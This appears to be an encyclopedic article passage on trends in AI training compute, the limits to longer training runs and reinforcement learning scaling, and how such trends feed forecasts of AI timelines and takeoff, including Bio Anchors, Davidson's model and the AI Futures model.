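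OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as big as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI didn't have enough time, problems to train on, or compute for experiments, and was under pressure from competitors to release something. Epoch AI expected the next generation, GPT-6, to use more compute than GPT-4.5.

GPT-5 was part of a wider pattern. Epoch AI notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times GPT-4's compute, while the compute used in the largest runs kept growing 5× a year. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, reports that Grok 4 had more pretraining data than any other model but was not markedly better than GPT-5 or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

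Newer figures from Anthropic are consistent with this. In December, Kaplan (2026) published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. According to a LessWrong post from the next day, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the article states that most of Anthropic's frontier models used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, a fifth of Grok 4's total. A later clarification on Twitter added that this includes reinforcement learning. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the claim covers "most" of the Claude models released in 2026, so the largest may well have used more.

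### More chips, better chips and longer runs

Training compute can grow because a developer uses more chips, buys faster ones or runs them for longer. Epoch AI fitted a separate trend to each for the ten largest models at any time since 2018:

| Source of growth | Growth per year | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69× | 41% |
| Longer training | 1.53× | 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41× | 27% |

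The shares are calculated from the logarithms of the growth rates, because the three factors multiply. The product of the three growth rates is 3.6× a year, below the 4.2× that Epoch AI measured directly, because many models lack a figure for at least one factor. Better utilisation may have added another 1.1× a year, but only 22 models had the data needed to estimate this.

Longer training runs will soon stop contributing to the growth in training compute. Epoch AI found that the duration of the largest language model runs has grown by about 1.4× a year since 2020, and it estimates that runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile. A developer that starts later can use better algorithms and chips, so a very long run ends up behind a shorter one that began after it.

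The limit follows from a short calculation. Suppose a company wants the best possible model by a fixed date and starts training L years before it:

1. The amount of computation is proportional to L.
2. Algorithms improve by about 3× a year and chips, for the same money, by 1.35×. Together that is 4.05× a year, or a continuous rate g = ln 4.05 ≈ 1.40.
3. Starting L years early means missing those gains, which cuts the value of each dollar of computation by a factor of e^(−gL).
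4. The product L × e^(−gL) is greatest when L = 1/g ≈ 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

If current trends continue, the largest runs will reach this length around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. The argument depends on teams being unable to adopt new algorithms or chips partway through a run. If the argument is right and nothing else changes, growth would slow from 5× a year to about 3.6×, or a doubling every 6.5 months.

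Developers could make up the difference with more chips, if enough are available. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing by about 2.5× a year, so the largest runs have been growing faster than the supply. Leading companies can sustain this for a while by taking a bigger share. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they quadrupled their compute every year while the world total tripled, their share would double in about two and a half years. Once their share could grow no further, sustaining growth of 4× a year would require the industry to more than double its investment annually, from a base of perhaps $1 trillion.

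### What the final run leaves out

In 2022 most important models came with a paper, and missing figures were mainly a nuisance. Now developers often withhold the number of parameters, the amount of data and the hardware. For some of these models, Epoch AI estimates training compute from test scores. For each test, it fits a curve to the scores of models with known compute, then uses the curve to find the compute that matches the new model's score. Its estimate is the median across tests. On models whose compute is known, the estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, the estimate was 4.6 times the true figure.

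Estimates like these are accurate enough to show a trend over many orders of magnitude, but they can't be used to test how well compute predicts performance, because calculating them requires assuming that relationship. They also don't work for reasoning models, whose scores depend partly on how long the model spends on each answer. Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP therefore has no compute figure for several leading systems of 2024 and 2025, including OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

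GPT-4.5 is an example of how imprecise compute estimates have become. The same list puts its training compute at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about an eighth of Grok 4's total, but Epoch AI wrote in its article on GPT-5 that it expected GPT-4.5 and Grok 4 to have cost roughly the same to train.

Leaving out the compute used for experiments matters more than it used to. Epoch AI concluded from press reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, with less going to final training runs and serving users. OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development then rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. So GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5, but a chart of final training runs shows a drop because GPT-5's final run was smaller.

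Even the final training run no longer has a clear boundary, because developers can use a large model to write training data for a smaller one. Epoch AI asks whether the smaller model's compute total should then include the compute used to train the larger one, which the 2022 definition leaves out.

The measure also excludes inference, the computation a model performs each time someone uses it. By 2025 inference took about half of OpenAI's compute, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). More inference compute can serve more customers, but it also lets a reasoning model compute for longer and give better answers, so part of what people take for the model's ability now comes from inference.

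### How far can reinforcement learning scale?

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that this shift to inference will continue because reinforcement learning uses compute so inefficiently. He starts from two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model, which plot scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, against compute on a logarithmic scale. With 100 times more inference, the score rises from about 20% to 80%, but with 100 times more reinforcement learning, it rises only from about 33% to 66%. The second slope is about half the first, so it takes about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times more inference. OpenAI's later chart for o3 fits this, with a rise from 26% to 88% over four orders of magnitude.

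Until recently developers could afford such increases because they used so little reinforcement learning to begin with. If reinforcement learning adds 1% to the cost of pretraining, ten times as much of it adds only 10%. But a chart that xAI showed at Grok 4's launch suggested that the company had used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. From there, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, and each one after that multiplies it by nearly ten. Ord estimates that an improvement as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times more reinforcement learning, which nobody could pay for. In November 2025, Ord expected another jump or two from reinforcement learning before it became too expensive, which would leave longer inference as the main way to turn compute into better results.

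Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that reinforcement learning helps largely by letting models use longer reasoning, but disputes Ord's numbers. The slopes come from a few points on charts without absolute values, and OpenAI had little reason to use reinforcement learning efficiently while it was still cheap. Ord's result is very sensitive to the slope. If the slope doubled, 100 times more reinforcement learning would give the same improvement that 10,000 times more gives at the original slope. In one comparison of training methods, a newer method had more than twice the slope of an older one. But the comparison used far less compute than o1 or o3, so it shows only that the slope can change.

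Epoch AI also replies that the cost of a given ability generally falls quickly, by an estimated 5 to 10× a year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used 43 million tokens to reach about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. That December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million tokens to reach the same score, for roughly a third of the price. This weakens Ord's claim that heavy inference costs will persist, but harder tasks can still be expensive when a model first manages them.

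A year after Ord's paper, progress had not visibly slowed. Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, which combines the results of many tests, has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. This is consistent with Ord's argument if most of the gain came from longer inference, but the index does not separate gains from longer inference from other gains.

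## Use in forecasts of AI timelines and takeoff

To turn a compute trend into a date for advanced AI, a forecaster also has to estimate how much compute such an AI would take to train, then find when that much compute will be available. Most of these forecasts are about transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual work people do.

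The best-known example is the Biological Anchors report that Ajeya Cotra wrote for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy in 2020. Its method has three parts:

1. Estimate the compute needed. Cotra used six "anchors" taken from biology and gave each a weight. Several start from the computing power of a human brain and differ in how far ahead the AI must learn to plan, from seconds to years. The highest counts all the computation in animal brains over evolutionary history.
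2. Project the compute available, from its price and from what companies will spend.
3. Allow for better algorithms. If a new method gets the same result with half the compute, each FLOP is worth two of the old ones. Training compute multiplied by all such gains since a reference date is called effective compute.

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report gave a median date of about 2050 for transformative AI. It came out two years before *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* and forecast compute prices and spending separately, so it didn't use that paper's trend or any later Epoch AI data.

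### Should timelines have doubled?

When Sevilla and colleagues announced their paper, they wrote that people should probably double the timelines in every analysis that had relied on OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time. For a pure extrapolation of compute, this is roughly right. Cotra's median anchor is about 10^34.4 FLOP, or 10.9 OOMs above GPT-3. The time needed to cover that distance is:

| Assumption | Compute doubles every 3.4 months | Compute doubles every 6 months | Ratio |
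|---|---|---|---|
| No better algorithms | 10.2 years | 18.1 years | 1.8 |
| Algorithms improve 3× a year | 7.1 years | 10.1 years | 1.4 |

The correction matters less the more a forecast relies on other sources of progress, and a limit on spending can remove its effect altogether. If no company will ever pay more than $20 billion for a training run, the compute available depends only on the price of chips once spending reaches that limit. A slower trend reaches the limit later but then gives the same compute as a faster one, so any threshold crossed after both have reached the limit has the same date under either trend. Doubling the timelines would therefore have been a mistake for forecasts that, like Cotra's, model prices, spending and algorithms separately.

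### The projection of March 2022

In March 2022 Tamay Besiroglu, Lennart Heim and Jaime Sevilla replaced Cotra's compute forecast with the trends from their own paper. Their projection, on Epoch AI's website, starts with compute doubling about every 6 months and eventually returns to about 20 months, in line with Moore's law. To estimate when, they repeated Carey's analysis of how long companies could afford the fast growth:

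| Scenario | Time for the price of compute to fall tenfold | Extra time from specialised chips | Fast growth lasts | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bearish | 12 years | almost none | about 8 years | 0.75 |
| Middle of the road | 7 years | about 3 years | about 12 years | 0.20 |
| Bullish | 4 years | about 6 years | about 18 years | 0.05 |

The weights are the three authors' best guesses. The simulation draws a "reversion date" R from the mixture and blends the two growth rates:

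growth rate at time t = (fast rate)^w × (slow rate)^(1 − w)

w = exp(−(t − 2022)² / (2 × (R − 2022)²))

Besiroglu and colleagues describe w as equal to ½ at the reversion date, but their formula gives e^(−½), or about 0.61. As a result, the doubling time on that date is 9.6 months instead of 11, and w takes about 18% longer than intended to reach ½ (9.4 years instead of 8 in the 8-year scenario). The discrepancy matters little for the next few years.

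The slow phase has a bigger problem. These are the median results:

| Year | Compute of the largest model (FLOP) | Range | Anchors passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 10^25.9 | 10^25.3 to 10^26.1 | 0 of 6 |
| 2030 | 10^28.7 | 10^26.7 to 10^29.5 | 0 of 6 |
| 2040 | 10^32.4 | 10^29.3 to 10^34.7 | 1 of 6 |
| 2050 | 10^35.3 | 10^31.8 to 10^38.9 | 3 of 6 |
| 2080 | 10^43.3 | 10^39.0 to 10^48.2 | 6 of 6 |

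In the projection, compute still doubles about every 13 months between 2050 and 2080, so growth never slows to the pace of Moore's law. Projected compute passes the median anchor around August 2046, with a 95% interval from June 2039 to July 2060. If compute doubled only every 20 months from 2040 on, the date would be late 2050.

Only the 2025 projection can be checked so far. Its upper bound was 10^26.14 FLOP. Grok 4 used about 10^26.7 FLOP, which is 6 times the median projection and 3.6 times the upper bound.

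Part of the miss comes from the choice of month. The simulation counts years from 2022, so "2025" probably means the start of the year. According to Epoch AI, the first model in its data above 10^26 FLOP was Grok-3, released in February 2025, so the compute record on 1 January was still within the projected range. By July the projected median would have risen to about 10^26.2 FLOP, about a third of Grok 4's total. That gap is within the error Epoch AI allows for its better compute estimates.

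The rest of the shortfall arose mainly because Besiroglu and colleagues estimated growth from all notable models since 2010, about 4× a year, and applied it to the largest one. The largest language models have grown by about 5× a year, and the difference compounds to a factor of 2.2 over three and a half years. The early start of the slowdown contributed less, since in the 8-year scenario the doubling time has risen only to 6.5 months by 2025.

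By September 2026 the projection's median had reached about 10^26.8 FLOP, slightly more than the compute used to train Grok 4, which was still the largest known training run.

Nobody can yet test the reversion date. Lohn and Musser (Georgetown's CSET, 2022) thought a slowdown might already have begun, because training was expensive and AI chips were scarce. In 2025, Epoch AI's *AI 2030* argued that the growth could feasibly continue until 2030, when the projection's shortest scenario ends.

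Even perfectly accurate compute projections would be little evidence for the August 2046 date, because it also assumes that Cotra's median anchor is right and that algorithms stop improving. Besiroglu and colleagues called their results "projections, not predictions" and expected Moore's law to break down at some point.

### Davidson's takeoff model

A fixed trend is even less suited to forecasting takeoff, the period in which AI goes from moderately capable to far beyond human ability. AI that can do research would change the trend. Tom Davidson built this feedback into a model in 2023, summarised in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. It works like this:

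1. Higher spending, better chips and better software raise the effective compute of the largest training run.
2. With more effective compute, AI can do a larger share of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value. Davidson estimated that AGI needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI that could readily do 20% of them.
3. AI then does some of the work of improving chips and software, and its growing usefulness attracts investment.
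4. Both raise effective compute further, and the loop repeats.

According to Open Philanthropy's page on the report, the model assumes that developers reach AGI by improving and scaling up current methods, without a new paradigm.

The faster compute grows, the less a fast takeoff depends on the feedback loop. John Crox, who reviewed Davidson's model in 2025, put its original growth in effective compute at about 2.5× a year. At that rate, crossing the 10,000-fold gap would take ten years without feedback. Scott Alexander reported on the blog Astral Codex Ten that Davidson expected it to take about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within another year. Most of the speed in that forecast therefore came from automated research and rising investment. At 12× a year, the rate Crox took from newer data, compute growth would cross the gap in less than four years without feedback.

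Software improvements can also drive the feedback loop without more chips. In Davidson's model, each doubling of research input yields 1.25 doublings of software efficiency. Once AI does all the research, better software means more research input, so progress can accelerate because this value is above 1. If it were below 1, each doubling would take longer than the last unless compute also grew.

Sevilla, Roldán and others at Epoch AI programmed the model in Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, according to the report's acknowledgements. But the model's inputs don't follow the 2022 trend. By default, world output grows by 3% a year, the share of it spent on chips by 19% and the share of chips used for training by 55%. Together, these increase training compute 1.9× a year before any improvement in hardware, compared with more than 4× a year in the 2022 paper's trend for all models since 2010.

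### Why the forecasts were too late

With these settings, Davidson's model predicted full automation of the economy around 2040. Crox replaced the inputs with later Epoch AI data, in which spending on the largest training runs grows about 2.5× a year, hardware compute per dollar grows 1.35 to 1.6×, and algorithms improve 3×. With these inputs and a much lower estimate of the compute needed for full automation, the model predicted a date around 2030.

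Alexander used Crox's comparison to explain why Biological Anchors had missed, in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026). Cotra and Davidson had come close on spending and on the price of compute. They had left out the lengthening of training runs, and they had been far too low on algorithms. The forecast for training compute below is the total divided by the algorithmic part:

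| Growth per year | Forecast | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | about 2.8× | 3.6× |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3× | 3.0× |
| Effective compute | 3.6× | 10.7× |

On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three quarters of the shortfall.

Cotra had warned that the algorithmic rate was the least researched part of the model. Its main source was the OpenAI study that Heim also cited, in which the compute needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 1.7× a year. Cotra chose a slower rate, reasoning that researchers make faster progress on narrow tasks with clear benchmarks than they would on transformative AI. This adjustment explains about a third of the error in the algorithmic rate, and the rest came from the OpenAI study itself. Alexander points to later research in which algorithmic progress was much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones,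 and matching AlexNet had become easy.

The March 2022 projection shows how much this one number matters. Adding algorithmic gains since 2020 to its median compute figures moves the date of the median anchor by as much as 15 years:

| Algorithmic progress | Median anchor passed |
|---|---|
| None, as published | August 2046 |
| 1.3× a year | about 2039 |
| 3× a year | about 2031 |

The new growth rates explain only part of the change in Davidson's date, though Astral Codex Ten credits them with all of it. In Crox's calculation, they alone moved the date from 2040 to late 2034. Crox also cut the effective compute required for full automation from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP, having judged that the AI systems of late 2024 could do about 2.5% of AI research tasks. That change alone gave 2032. Both changes together gave late 2028, and Crox's final estimate of 2030 allowed for some slowing of growth.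 So about half of the correction came from data on compute and algorithms, and half from Crox's opinion of what AI could already do.

A published reply to Alexander objects to Cotra's whole method. It argues that a chain of rough guesses can give a useful answer when each is off by about a factor of two, since five such errors typically combine to a factor of less than five. But an estimate of the compute needed for AGI could be off by any amount, and averaging several anchors doesn't help if none has a real connection to the answer. The reply's main example is the evolution anchor, which mostly counts the brains of nematode worms. Alexander answers that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, and that the most plausible one, a human brain planning over hours or days, gives nearly the same date by itself.

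Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early critic of the report, had expected AI to arrive sooner because researchers would find new paradigms that could not be predicted from compute trends. According to the reply, reasoning models are such a paradigm, since they brought large gains while GPT-5 used at most about ten times GPT-4's training compute. Alexander considers the change too small to count as a new paradigm.

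This part of the dispute is hard to settle because almost any discovery can be counted as an increase in effective compute. If a new method gets better results from the same amount of training compute, analysts record it as algorithmic progress, and the trend in effective compute continues. Effective compute is therefore convenient for describing past progress, but this doesn't show that anyone could have predicted the size of the next gain.

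### The AI Futures model

Newer forecasts rely less on comparisons with the brain. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, starts from the performance of existing systems. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures each model's "time horizon", which is how long a human would need for the tasks that the model can complete with a given reliability. The forecasters choose a horizon at which AI could replace a company's entire programming staff and estimate the effective compute needed to reach it.

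In the forecasting model, training compute makes AI systems more capable, and compute for experiments lets researchers, human or AI, test more ideas. The model uses a projection of the leading AI company's compute rather than the 2022 paper's trend across published systems. The forecasters expect the company's compute to grow more slowly as companies run into limits on chip production, investment and energy.

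In December 2025 this slowdown and slower growth in research staff delayed the model's forecast date for a superhuman coder by about a year. In total, the date moved from January 2027 in the group's previous model to December 2031 in the new one. Of the remaining delay of roughly four years, smaller benefits from early automation accounted for two years, the need for experiment compute for one, and revised parameters for one.

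Slower compute growth has a larger effect in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), which assumes that algorithmic progress depends on investment in compute. Compute and time horizons both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, from which the paper derives that the two rates are proportional. If compute growth halved, a time horizon that had been doubling every six months would double every twelve. The paper illustrates this with OpenAI's compute spending since 2018 and the company's forecasts to 2030, not the trend from Sevilla et al. (2022).

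The proportional result rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI improves its own software ever faster without more compute. The AI Futures model allows for one if better "research taste", meaning skill at choosing and interpreting experiments, is enough to keep progress accelerating after AI has taken over all the research. In the median case it would not be enough, and each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the one before. Successive doublings get faster in 38% of simulations. In the rest, takeoff depends more on growing compute and on further automation of coding.

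The group's dates have since changed considerably. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that AI was advancing at about 65% of the pace in their 2025 scenario, AI 2027, a figure they later raised to 75%. At 65%, the scenario's takeoff would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, and they expected slower growth in compute and staff to delay it further, leaving aside any help from AI. A member of the AI Futures Project told a reader that the expected slowdown mainly extends the late end of the forecast. By April, Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

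Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made a larger revision in November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's own contribution had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%. They all now expect AI that can replace every human AI researcher to arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development. The evidence comes from one company, and they have not determined why their model was wrong.

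The date moved because of new evidence about how much AI was already speeding up research, and compute had little to do with it. In August the model still used the compute projections from December 2025, although Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, had come to expect more investment. If AI does take over that research in 2027, a gradual slowdown in compute growth would have little time to delay that change, though it could still lengthen the takeoff that follows.
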